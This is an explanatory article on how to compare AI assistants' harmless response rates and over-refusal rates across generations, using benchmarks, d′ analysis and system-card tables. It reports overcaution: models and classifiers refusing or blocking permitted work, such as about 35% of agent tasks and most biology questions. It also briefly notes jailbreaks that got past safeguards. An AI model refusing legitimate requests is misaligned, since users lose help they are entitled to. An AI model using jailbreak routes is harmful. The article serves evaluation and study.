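# Comparing helpfulness and harmlessness scores across generations of AI assistants

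## The two scores, the frontier, and what would count as an improvement

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude should refuse some requests and answer many more. It can fail by helping someone do harm, or by refusing someone who wanted nothing harmful, perhaps because the question contained an alarming word. Developers train assistants to avoid both failures and test for both before release. They often report that a new model refuses more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than the model it replaces. That would be an achievement, because in many earlier models a gain on one side came with a loss on the other. Whether a given model has improved on both sides depends a good deal on how the developer measured it.

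The claim rests on two numbers. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful test requests to which the model gives no harmful help, and higher is better. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses, and lower is better. A model can reach a harmless response rate of 100% by refusing every request, or an over-refusal rate of zero by answering every request, so neither rate means much without the other.

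A model's operating point is the pair of scores, over-refusal rate and harmless response rate, that it has in one configuration on one test. The configuration includes things like the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the conversation. On a plot with the over-refusal rate on the horizontal axis and the harmless response rate on the vertical axis, each operating point is a dot, and the best position is the top left corner. Claude Opus 4.5 was very near that corner, with a harmless response rate of 99.78% and an over-refusal rate of 0.23%, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum.

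A Pareto improvement makes at least one of the two scores better and neither worse. For a given generation of models, the frontier is the set of operating points at which neither score can improve unless the other gets worse. Many pairs of models have no clear winner in this sense. In *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview refused fewer harmless requests than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.06% against 0.71%), but Opus 4.6 gave less harmful help, with a harmlessness score of 99.27% against 97.84%. Moving from either model to the other is therefore not a Pareto improvement.

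### From preference scores to paired prompts

The practice of scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately owes much to Anthropic's early work on training assistants. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers talk to language models and choose between two candidate responses at each turn. In some conversations the workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful response. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They turned the choices into separate Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, similar to the ratings chess players get from their wins and losses. The two goals conflicted. A preference model, which learns to predict the response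 people will choose, did much worse than chance on one kind of data if it had learned mainly from the other.

Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) presented an early version of the frontier plot, showing helpfulness Elo against harmlessness Elo for several models at successive stages of training. Its new method used an AI system, instead of human labelers, to judge harm against a short list of written principles. The resulting models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human feedback alone. In the earlier project, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. This time, according to the plot's caption, raters were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The researchers say this is why their purely helpful model and their helpful-and-harmless model did not differ more in harmlessness,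 so the instructions to raters affected where the models fell on the plot.

Elo scores are also hard to compare across generations because only the differences between models mean anything. A percentage on a fixed list of prompts looks easier to compare. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote such a list by hand for *XSTest*. It has 250 safe questions, 25 in each of ten types, which resemble unsafe questions only on the surface. Some use a violent verb in an innocent sense, some ask about events inside a video game, and others ask for definitions, historical facts or private details of fictional characters. The researchers then made the smallest edit that would turn a safe question into a clearly unsafe one, for example by changing the target of a verb from a thing to a person. This gave only 200 unsafe questions because, in the discrimination and privacy types, each one is paired with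 two safe questions. A model that reacts to vocabulary alone will treat both members of a pair alike.

Human annotators sorted the responses into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. They counted any direct attempt to answer as compliance, even if it was inaccurate. Over-refusal is therefore much narrower than the helpfulness the crowdworkers judged in 2022, because a model can answer every harmless question badly and still have an over-refusal rate of zero.

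XSTest soon became easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, noted that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, could already answer nearly all of the 250 safe questions properly, and Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page, which covers 81 models, now lists the test as saturated. Cui and colleagues wanted something larger and harder, so they automated the writing:

1. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote 2,000 harmful "seed" prompts in each of ten categories.
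2. The same model rewrote each seed into five prompts that should sound alarming but be harmless.
3. Three other language models voted on each prompt, and those that a majority judged safe went into the harmless set.

The result was about 80,000 harmless prompts. A hard subset of around 1,000 contains prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused, and 600 toxic prompts serve to catch models that answer everything. In a check of the voting against expert labels, the three models passed 16% of the toxic prompts as safe. Since few rewritten prompts were toxic to begin with, the researchers estimate that under 2% of the final set is toxic. A model with perfect judgement would still refuse those prompts, so a difference of a percentage point near the bottom of the scale may be only labelling error. The problem could be worse in the hard subset, because the researchers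 chose prompts that models had refused, and models are more likely to refuse a prompt that really is harmful.

Developers now run their own paired tests and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covers harmful and benign requests in adjacent sections. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had high harmless response rates on single-turn harmful requests and over-refusal rates among the lowest of any recent model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two sets of safeguards, reports that the model rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Anthropic's cards provide many examples because the company discloses its changes of method, which is no reason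 to think its comparisons are worse than those of developers who disclose less.

### More cautious, or better at telling the difference

A new model that refuses more harmful requests and also more harmless ones may be no better at recognising harm and may simply refuse more readily. Much of the variation between models seems to be of this kind. Cui and colleagues plotted 32 models on both refusal rates and found a rank correlation of 0.89, meaning that models that refused toxic prompts more often generally refused safe ones more often too.

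Signal detection theory separates the two explanations. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models choose to act, describes the theory as modeling an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. We can model an assistant the same way by giving every request a score for how harmful it looks. Harmful requests score higher on average, but the two groups overlap, and the assistant refuses any request above the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. To answer fewer harmful requests and also refuse fewer harmless ones, the assistant has to score the two groups so that they overlap less.

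The distance between the groups, in units of their spread, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is 1.645 and z(5%) is −1.645. The companion measure, the criterion c, is minus half the sum of the same two z-values. It locates the threshold, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily. The following example compares an old model with two possible successors and assumes for now that every harmless response to a harmful request is a refusal.

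| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 95% | 5% | 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 | 0.00 |
| Successor A | 98% | 11% | 2.054 + 1.227 = 3.28 | −0.41 |
| Successor B | 98% | 5% | 2.054 + 1.645 = 3.70 | −0.20 |

Both successors have the same harmless response rate, so this figure alone does not distinguish them. Successor A has the same d′ as the old model, allowing for rounding, so only its caution changed. Successor B is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It is also a little more cautious, but its better discrimination lets it catch more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones.

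Successor B is also a Pareto improvement, which we can see without a formula. A Pareto improvement on these two refusal shares always raises d′, but d′ can also rise when one of the scores gets worse. We can also use d′ to compare points that the Pareto test leaves unranked, but this assumes that the two groups of requests have bell-shaped score distributions with equal spread.

Real figures show the same pattern, more roughly. Röttger and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 with and without its original safety-minded system prompt. With the prompt it fully refused 99.5% of the unsafe questions and 38% of the safe ones; without it, 97.5% and 14%. The formula gives a d′ of about 2.9 in the first case and 3.0 in the second. Removing the prompt cut the full refusals of safe questions by almost two thirds, yet the model was hardly any better or worse at separating the two sets. (One refusal fewer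 among the 200 unsafe questions would lower the first figure by about a quarter of a point, so the difference of 0.1 is noise.)

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, ran this experiment on a larger scale. They gave 13 models eight families of system prompt, each at three levels of explicitness, and kept the user requests the same. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering, and average c fell from 0.553 to 0.302. As the instructions became more explicit, c fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while d′ barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41 at the three levels). The wording of the system prompt affected d′ somewhat, but d′ differed far more between models. A developer can therefore raise the harmless response rate in an afternoon by editing the system prompt,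 so a buyer should check how over-refusal changed before treating a higher rate as an improvement.

One case in the XSTest data fits less neatly. When Mistral added a safety prompt to its 7B model, full refusals rose from 23.5% to 87.5% on the unsafe questions and from 0.8% to 9.6% on the safe ones, which raises d′ from about 1.7 to 2.5. Mistral had deliberately left the model unmoderated, so its few refusals before the prompt was added were poor evidence of how well it could tell unsafe questions from safe ones. A d′ calculated from refusals measures only the discrimination that shows up in the model's behaviour.

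### Where the picture breaks down

Each model contributes one point, but the theory describes a curve. A hospital test or a spam filter usually has a threshold that someone can adjust to trace the whole trade-off, but a chat assistant normally doesn't. Gupta and Tanwisuth got several points per model by varying the system prompt, but they drew their curves using the equal-spread formula, and they say the curves are not threshold sweeps. When two models are far apart on the plot, any judgment about which discriminates better depends heavily on the equal-spread assumption.

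If every harmless response is treated as a refusal, d′ is about 5.3 for Mythos Preview and 4.9 for Opus 4.6. But an over-refusal rate of 0.06% is only six requests in ten thousand, and this far out in the tail, a handful of prompts or a slightly different curve can change the order. The average also hides where the harmful answers were, which matters to an operator worried about drugs. Almost all of Mythos Preview's deficit came from one category, illegal and controlled substances, where it failed more than a quarter of the time, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6.

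Both scores, and d′, depend on the test as much as on the model. The same model, Claude 2.1, refused 73% of the full OR-Bench set and 99.8% of its hard subset. Gupta and Tanwisuth had the same problem because they tested ten models on 850 requests and three expensive frontier models on only 28 to 30. When they repeated the analysis on matched subsets, the absolute estimates changed, but the main effects on caution kept their direction. A high score on an easy test is also weak evidence. Röttger and colleagues warn that failing XSTest shows a specific weakness, but doing well on it does not necessarily show a general strength.

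A model may also respond to a dangerous request without refusing or complying, by giving general safety advice or asking what the user is trying to do. Cui and colleagues call refusal "a false binary" for this reason, although their own benchmark depends on that binary. Stanford AIMS's *OR-Bench* release labels each response "refused" or "not refused" by looking for stock refusal phrases, so a safe and useful reply to a toxic prompt counts as unsafe if it contains none of those phrases. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, plain compliance and plain refusal together made up only about three fifths of all responses, and around a third were requests for clarification. The labels behind those shares are rough (a human rater agreed with 72 of 105), and many of the requests tested obedience to conflicting instructions rather than harm. Still, responses between refusal and compliance are clearly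 too common to ignore, and they matter more for recent models whose training teaches them to help within safe limits.

When an assistant can take actions, refusing may not be the safe choice. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) gives the example of a request to dispatch firefighters to a burning building, where refusing could be among the most harmful things the system does. Plaut's tasks therefore have a safety score and a helpfulness score from 0 to 3, and neither depends on whether the model refused.

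### Better on the test, better in use, a better frontier

"The new model is safer and more helpful" can mean three things, and evidence for one often only weakly supports the others. The most modest claim is that the new model beats its predecessor on this test. Two operating points are enough to support that claim if the test was the same for both models and the differences are larger than chance would produce.

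A new model with better scores may not be better in use, because users send a different mix of requests from the one in a test set and deal with a product that includes more than the model. In June 2026 Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on requests related to its usage policy, user wellbeing, or bias and integrity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam saw Fable 5 refuse about 35% of the test's long multi-step tasks. Fable 5 flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to an older model partway through. Both findings can be correct, since the requests were different and, as Anthropic's later card acknowledges, the safeguards around Fable 5 at launch blocked more legitimate uses than those of Fable 5.1. A product can also be safer than the bare model, as when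 the system prompt on Anthropic's own website improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests.

The ratio of harmless to harmful requests also matters, but neither d′ nor the plot reflects it. XSTest has 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe ones, while most people who use an assistant are not trying to do harm. If there were a thousand harmless requests for every harmful one, an extra percentage point of over-refusal would mean ten more harmless requests refused for each harmful one received.

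The most ambitious claim is that the whole frontier has moved, so that models can now reach combinations of scores that no earlier model could. Showing that one successor beats one predecessor cannot establish this, because the predecessor may have been well short of the frontier. Llama 2 with its original system prompt was in roughly that position. By deleting text from the prompt, Meta could cut full refusals of safe questions from 38% to 14%, while refusals of unsafe questions fell by only two percentage points. A successor with the same results would have looked like a large advance over the model as first released, without moving the frontier.

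An observed frontier shows what developers have managed so far, which may fall short of what is possible. Plaut trained four small open models for safety, for helpfulness, for one and then the other, and for both at once, then tested them on agent tasks with simulated tools. The resulting models fell close to one downward-sloping line, with a squared correlation of 0.77 between the two scores and no clear Pareto improvement. Training on both goals together produced another point on the line. Yet better combinations were possible, because the training data included behaviour that did well on both, such as gathering information first and then offering the user clear options. The line marked the limit of what this training method found with models of this size. Showing that a frontier has moved between generations requires testing many models from each, preferably in several configurations,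 on one unchanged test.

A reader judging a claim of progress can start with the developer's own report, checking which scores it gives, for which configuration, and against which older model. The next step is to find out whether the test prompts and the grader stayed the same. The grader is the person or, usually, the language model that decides whether a response was harmful or a refusal. If the prompts, grader, grading rules or model settings changed, the difference between two scores has no clear meaning. Even if they all stayed the same, a newer model may have seen the prompts in training or may recognise that it is being tested. The written rules on what counts as harmful may also have changed between releases, in which case a higher score can reflect a different standard. Studies in which researchers ran successive models through one fixed test avoid several of these problems, so they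 are the next place to look. If they don't settle the question, someone will have to run a new evaluation that includes the older models.

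## What the developer chose to measure and report

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 as an upgrade to Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the system card, Anthropic describes the new model's handling of harmful and sensitive requests as comparable overall to its predecessor's, but with better timing in raising concerns. The claim is modest, and the card has enough detail to check it. It gives both scores for both models in two configurations. The first uses no system prompt and runs through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses. The second adds a near-final version of the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site.

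| Configuration | Model | Harmless response rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| API, no system prompt | Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% | 0.40% |
| API, no system prompt | Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 0.59% |
| claude.ai system prompt | Sonnet 4.6 | 98.29% | 0.99% |
| claude.ai system prompt | Sonnet 5 | 99.20% | 1.54% |

Without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 scores worse than Sonnet 4.6 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. With the claude.ai prompt, it gives harmful help less often but refuses more harmless requests. The comparison therefore depends on the system prompt, though Sonnet 5 is not a Pareto improvement in either case. Each of the four differences is larger than the sum of the two models' margins of error, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

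The models look "comparable" if the reader compares harmless response rates, all four of which are above 96%, but less so if the reader compares the share of harmful requests the models helped with. That share rose from 2.29% to 3.35% on the API, an increase of nearly half, and fell from 1.71% to 0.80% on claude.ai.

The changes were also concentrated in a few subjects. Anthropic attributes the loss on the API mainly to answers about illegal substances, where advice on reducing harm sometimes included specific doses. The extra refusals came mostly from questions about explosives, including safety procedures and regulation. The averages could therefore lead a mining company to underestimate how often its questions would be refused, and a drug counselling service to underestimate how often it would get harmful answers.

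The d′ calculation from the previous section is inconclusive. If every harmless response counts as a refusal, d′ falls from about 4.65 to 4.35 without a prompt and rises from about 4.45 to 4.57 with one. The rise is small and depends on rates close to 0% or 100%, so it is weak evidence that Sonnet 5 on claude.ai discriminates better. If the two models had different claude.ai prompts, some of the change is due to the prompt.

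A harmless response rate and an over-refusal rate describe an operating point only if they come from the same configuration. If someone combined Sonnet 5's harmless response rate with the prompt (99.20%) and its over-refusal rate without it (0.59%), the model would appear better on both measures than Sonnet 4.6 on claude.ai (98.29% and 0.99%). Anthropic doesn't combine the figures this way, but a journalist who picks one from each column could do so unintentionally.

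### Which predecessor, and which test

Anthropic points out that Sonnet 5 on claude.ai had the highest harmless response rate of the recent models it tested. Sonnet 5 also had the highest over-refusal rate of those models, in both configurations, which Anthropic describes as low in absolute terms and slightly above Sonnet 4.6's. Both descriptions are accurate, but Anthropic ranks Sonnet 5 against all the recent models only when describing harmlessness. Readers should compare both scores against the same models.

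The choice of older model can also change the result. On the API, Sonnet 5 is worse than Claude Opus 4.8 on both scores. Compared with Claude Mythos Preview, it gives less harmful help but refuses more. The fairest comparison is usually with the model customers will be moving from, which is presumably Sonnet 4.6 for most Sonnet 5 customers.

The results for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, show a different split between the API and claude.ai. On the API without a system prompt, Anthropic reports a harmless response rate of 94.67%, down from 96.94% for Fable 5. Over-refusal was practically zero for both models, so developers got more harmful answers with almost no reduction in needless refusals. On claude.ai, the harmless response rates were almost identical (99.53% for Fable 5.1 and 99.54% for Fable 5), and over-refusal fell from 0.59% to 0.34%. The claude.ai system prompt raised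 Fable 5.1's harmless response rate by nearly five points, about twice the gap between the best and worst of the five models on the API.

The predecessor's score should come from the new card, or at least from the same table. In its June card for Fable 5, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.51% on claude.ai. In the September table, the same model scored 99.54%, and Anthropic attributes such shifts to routine updates of its tests. Comparing Fable 5.1's 99.53% with the June figure would suggest an improvement of about one point, which the September table does not show.

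All of these scores come from single-turn tests, in which the model answers one message. Longer conversations can produce very different results. On single messages about suicide and self-harm that might indicate risk, Fable 5 responded harmlessly 99.34% of the time on the API. When a simulated user kept the conversation going, Anthropic judged only 58% (±14 points) of the model's conversations appropriate throughout. The claude.ai prompt raised that to 96%. Reporting only the single-turn result would leave out the 58% figure, which is the most worrying number in that part of the card.

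For multi-turn conversations, Anthropic reports an appropriate response rate for each topic but no matching refusal rate for harmless conversations, so a reader can't plot an operating point. If a new model had become more wary in long conversations and refused more harmless requests, these results might not show it. Anthropic's tests in Claude Code, its programming tool, did show a trade-off. Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones.

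Comparisons are sometimes missing for an ordinary reason, so it makes sense to check a table's caption before becoming suspicious of a blank. The Sonnet 5 card has no scores for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on its revised test of tracking and surveillance. Anthropic says this is because it had withdrawn both models under a US export control directive.

The harmlessness tables in these cards include only Claude models, so they don't show how Sonnet 5 compares with assistants from OpenAI or Google. A reader would need those companies' own documents to make that comparison, and these may not report an over-refusal rate.

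### Harmless requests that the classifiers block

Fable 5.1 had the lowest over-refusal rates in its card, 0% on the API and 0.34% on claude.ai. Anthropic measured these rates without the additional safeguards used in production. The most important of those safeguards are classifiers, automated systems that check for dangerous subjects. For cybersecurity, a probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes anything that looks cyber-related to a separate language model. The probe and the language model together then decide whether to block the conversation.

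A test without classifiers will count a harmless request as answered even if a real user would have found it blocked. The size of the error is easy to work out. If the classifiers block a share b of harmless requests and the model refuses a share r of the rest, the user meets an over-refusal rate of

b + (1 − b) × r

Suppose, purely for illustration, that b is 2%. With r at 0.34%, the total is 2.33%, about seven times the published rate.

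Some of Anthropic's other measurements suggest that the omission matters. The company sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, such as patching a known flaw. It then checked how much of this traffic each model's classifiers would block. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly less than Fable 5's but more than those of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Yet in the over-refusal table, Fable 5.1 has the lowest rate of the three, at 0% on the API, compared with 0.09% for Opus 5 and 0.59% for Sonnet 5. A security team that chose among these three by over-refusal rate could end up with the model whose classifiers block the most defensive work.

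Biology is a more extreme case. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The company knew this would stop many legitimate questions, but it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its testing. That was a large change for anyone asking about lab results or symptoms, but an over-refusal rate measured without classifiers would have stayed the same, because Anthropic had changed only the classifier.

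Safeguards can also lower scores on tests of ability. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points to Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but looser safeguards. Fable scored lower because tasks unrelated to cybersecurity triggered its cyber safeguards.

An over-refusal test may miss most of the classifiers' mistakes even when the classifiers are on. In June, Anthropic scored Fable 5 with its classifiers active and Mythos 5, the same model, without them. Their over-refusal rates on the API were 0.01% and 0.03%, a difference within the margin of error. These results are hard to reconcile with a product that blocked almost every biology question, unless the harmless prompts rarely triggered the classifiers or the scoring counted blocked requests as answered. The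 Sonnet 5 card then repeated the Fable 5 figures in the same tables as Sonnet 5's, which Anthropic had measured with production safeguards off.

Blocked requests are hard to score because a block often doesn't end in a refusal. In Anthropic's apps, Fable 5 handed a blocked request to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and told the user. The API returned a refusal with a reason by default. Outside testers handled these cases differently, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the DeepLearning.AI article that reported the 35% refusal rate on Agents' Last Exam. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers as Fable 5's and published a blended score. Another firm, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. It published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that treated every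 refusal as a failure. Publishing both sets is better because a weaker answer is still more useful to the user than no answer.

Anthropic defined "false positive" in two different ways within a month. In the September card, it uses the term for requests that the classifier is not intended to block, and adds that it will continue to block some benign or borderline uses on purpose, as a safety margin. A month earlier, it had counted very low-risk requests inside that margin as false positives. The distinction makes no difference to a person whose harmless request is blocked, so an over-refusal rate for the whole product should include both intended and unintended blocks of harmless requests.

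Leaving out the classifiers also makes a product look less safe than it is. One outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreaks (techniques for getting round safeguards). But Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for such requests within hours. On the plot from the previous section, adding classifiers usually moves a model's dot upward, toward less harmful help, and to the right, toward more over-refusal, but the bare model's score doesn't show how far. As paddo points out, the fallback can also add risk, since most of the successful attacks in Anthropic's coding and browser tests of Fable 5.1 hit a fallback model.

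Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again presents one model under two names. The company says Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow it to offer the model to everyone, so the version the public receives includes those safeguards.

Near the start of the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic states that its tests include safeguards unless it specifies otherwise. In the harmlessness section, it specifies that the results are for the model without the safeguards used in production, so someone who read only the introduction would wrongly assume that those results included them.

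### Averages over thinking modes

Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, a mode that developers call thinking. Customers can turn it off on some models, and scores can differ between the two modes. Anthropic combines the results for both modes if a model offers both, and otherwise reports the only mode available. In the June cards, the Sonnet and Opus rows are therefore combined figures, while the Fable and Mythos rows are for thinking alone.

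This can make a new model appear to have improved when it hasn't. Suppose an older model has a harmless response rate of 98% with thinking on and 94% with it off. The developer averages the two and reports 96%. Its successor always has thinking on and scores 98%. The table shows a gain of two points, although the rate is the same for customers who already had thinking on.

Averaging scores across modes can also make a model seem worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones than it is in either mode. For example, a model might refuse 98% of harmful requests and 11% of harmless ones with thinking on, and 89% and 2% with thinking off. Its d′ is 3.28 in both modes, since only its caution changes. The average refusal rates, which no customer gets in either mode, are 93.5% and 6.5%, and they give a d′ of 3.03. A rival with the same discrimination but only one mode would still score 3.28.

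Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 both have combined scores, so comparing them is fair in this respect, though the comparison could still hide a gain in one mode and a loss in the other. Comparisons between Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 are less reliable because any effect of thinking can't be separated from the difference between the models. Averages over the 16 policy areas and seven languages can also hide differences, as the explosives and drug questions showed.

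### The developers' case for choosing their own measures

Developers have good reasons for some of these choices. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic notes that system prompts and classifiers differ between products and change on a different schedule from the models, and it calls its own Fable 5 results a snapshot from early June. The August biology update was one such change. A score for the bare model stays valid longer and better reflects what training achieved. It is also the relevant score for a developer who adds no system prompt, but most businesses will write their own, so neither of Anthropic's configurations will match theirs.

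Anthropic also describes the bare model's results as the more conservative view of its behaviour. That is right for harmful requests, because the omitted safeguards would have stopped some of the harmful answers. But the omitted classifiers would also have blocked some harmless requests, so the bare model's over-refusal rate makes the product look better than it is. A cautious report would give the bare model's harmless response rate and the full product's over-refusal rate. It would then add the bare model's over-refusal rate and the full product's harmless response rate, so that readers don't mistake the first two figures for the performance of a single system.

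The case for updating tests is stronger, because people find new ways to misuse models and old tests become too easy. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic refreshed its prompts on violence to put less weight on persuasive rhetoric and more on planning and logistics, which seems closer to the harm that matters. Keeping the old set forever would have kept scores comparable but measured the wrong thing. Developers can change a test and still compare models fairly, provided they run the older models on the new version. Otherwise, readers learn more about the new model but can't reliably judge progress.

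Strict grading has a similar justification. Anthropic says it grades responses to harmful requests conservatively so that it can see more kinds of failure, and that many of the answers it counted against Fable 5.1 actively discouraged drug use. Strict grading helps engineers find faults, but a buyer who relies on the harmless response rate may overestimate the danger, and part of an apparent decline in that rate may reflect a more detailed style of advice.

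Anthropic says that refining the broad classifiers before releasing Fable 5 would have delayed general access by weeks or months. That may well justify releasing a product that blocks too much, but it doesn't justify leaving the blocks out of the over-refusal rate. Anthropic has been open about the blocks elsewhere.

Anthropic's Sonnet 5 card includes a pair of results in which the new model lost on both scores, though the company could have hidden the loss by reporting only the harmless response rate on claude.ai. But even an honest developer can mislead readers by choosing which comparisons to emphasise after seeing the results. Two scores, two configurations and three possible predecessors make twelve comparisons. If a new model were no better than the old ones and each comparison were an independent coin toss, the chance that none favoured it would be 1 in 4,096. Real comparisons overlap,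 so the true chance is higher, but a determined writer will nearly always find something that improved. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing the main comparison before they see the results, though readers usually can't check whether they did.

### A checklist for reading a claim

1. Find both scores. If the developer gives no over-refusal rate, treat the claim as being about caution only.
2. Check that both scores come from the same configuration, and that this configuration resembles your own use.
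3. Look for the model that customers are moving from, and take its scores from the new report.
4. Find out whether the production classifiers were on. If they were, ask how the developer counted blocked and rerouted requests.
5. Check whether thinking was on, off or averaged, for the old model as well as the new one.
6. Compare the difference with the margins of error, then look at the subjects you care about before relying on the average.
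7. See whether results for long conversations and for agents agree with the single-message scores.
8. Read the tables before the summary. Words such as "comparable" and "low" can cover a change that matters to you.

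## Whether the test prompts changed

A released model normally stays the same, so its scores can show whether the test has changed. If its score moves between two reports by more than chance would explain, the developer has probably changed the prompts, grader, grading rules or model settings. Changing any of these makes a new edition of the test. This check is easy to do for Claude models because Anthropic usually publishes scores for several older models beside the new one's.

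The table below shows scores for six models across six system cards. Each cell lists the harmless response rate, then the over-refusal rate, in percent. From May 2026 onward, the figures are for the API without a system prompt.

| Model | Sonnet 4.5 card, Sept 2025 | Opus 4.6 card, Feb 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 card, Feb 2026 | Opus 4.8 card, May 2026 | Sonnet 5 card, June 2026 | Opus 5 card, July 2026 |
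|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 99.29 / 0.02 | 97.95 / 0.09 | 97.89 / 0.08 | – | – | – |
| Opus 4.6 | – | 99.64 / 0.68 | 99.63 / 0.66 | – | – | – |
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | – | 99.38 / 0.41 | 98.18 / 0.40 | 97.71 / 0.40 | – |
| Mythos Preview | – | – | – | 97.23 / 0.05 | 95.86 / 0.01 | – |
| Opus 4.8 | – | – | – | 97.98 / 0.36 | 97.46 / 0.35 | 97.46 / 0.35 |
| Sonnet 5 | – | – | – | – | 96.65 / 0.59 | 96.65 / 0.59 |

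Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful help on 0.71% of the harmful requests in September 2025 and on 2.05% in February 2026. Anthropic ran the September test only in English and the February test in seven languages, but the added languages explain only about half of the increase. On the English prompts alone, the February rate was still 1.40%. Anthropic had also added new English prompts, including a category on high-yield explosives.

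Opus 4.5's over-refusal rate also shifted, from 0.23% at release, according to the LessWrong commentary cited earlier, to 0.83% in the February card for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had added Hindi in between, and Opus 4.5 refused 1.49% of harmless requests in that language. But the average for the other six languages is 0.72%, so Hindi accounts for only about 0.1 percentage points of the increase. Most of the increase must have another cause, and the new prompts are the obvious candidate.

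Small updates matter much less. Between the two February cards, no model's overall score on either measure moved by more than 0.08 points.

Sonnet 4.6's scores drifted the most. Its share of harmful answers rose from 0.62% to 1.82% and then to 2.29%, nearly four times the original figure, although the model was the same. The grader also changed during the first of these steps, so the prompts don't account for the whole rise. Over the same months, its over-refusal rate stayed at 0.40% or 0.41%, so a steady over-refusal rate is not evidence that the harmful prompts stayed the same.

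Comparing the scores from each model's own launch card can understate an improvement or exaggerate a decline. Sonnet 4.5 launched with a harmless response rate of 99.29% and Sonnet 4.6 with 99.38%, which looks like almost no progress. But when Anthropic ran both models on the same edition of the test, the rate of harmful answers was 2.11% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.62% for Sonnet 4.6. The launch score then fell by 2.7 points, to 96.65% for Sonnet 5, but the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 on the June edition is only 1.1 points.

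Scores that don't change at all should also be checked. The July figures for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 match June's to the hundredth of a point, including the margins of error. A new run would almost certainly have produced slightly different numbers, so Anthropic presumably reused the old ones. That is fine if the new model was tested on exactly the same edition of the prompts. There is some doubt about this because Anthropic describes its July methods as "largely similar" to June's, and one subscore did change. Opus 4.8's harmless response rate on single messages about suicide and self-harm rose from 99.21% to 99.28%.

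Sometimes a model's score changes in only one configuration. As described in the previous section, Fable 5's score on claude.ai rose one point between June and September, but its API score did not change. New test prompts should have affected both scores, so a revised system prompt is a more likely cause, unless the API score, like some others, was carried over from June.

### Saturation and the harder prompts

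Developers often change their prompts because the old ones have become too easy. A test is saturated when nearly every model scores close to the maximum, which makes it hard to tell which model is better. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that both halves of its single-turn test were becoming saturated. By February 2026, all four models it compared had harmless response rates of about 98% or more, and each refused less than 1% of the harmless requests.

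Anthropic therefore tried a second, harder set of prompts alongside the standard one. The standard set had about 6,000 prompts, all written by hand. For the harder set, the company generated prompts synthetically in 14 policy areas and rewrote each in several styles. The rewriting made harmful requests less explicit and gave harmless ones elaborate justifications or an academic setting. This produced 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts in each area, for a total of 140,000, all in English.

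| Model | Standard set: harmless response rate | Standard set: over-refusal rate | Harder set: harmless response rate | Harder set: over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 97.95% | 0.09% | 98.40% | 8.50% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 98.70% | 0.26% | 98.62% | 6.01% |
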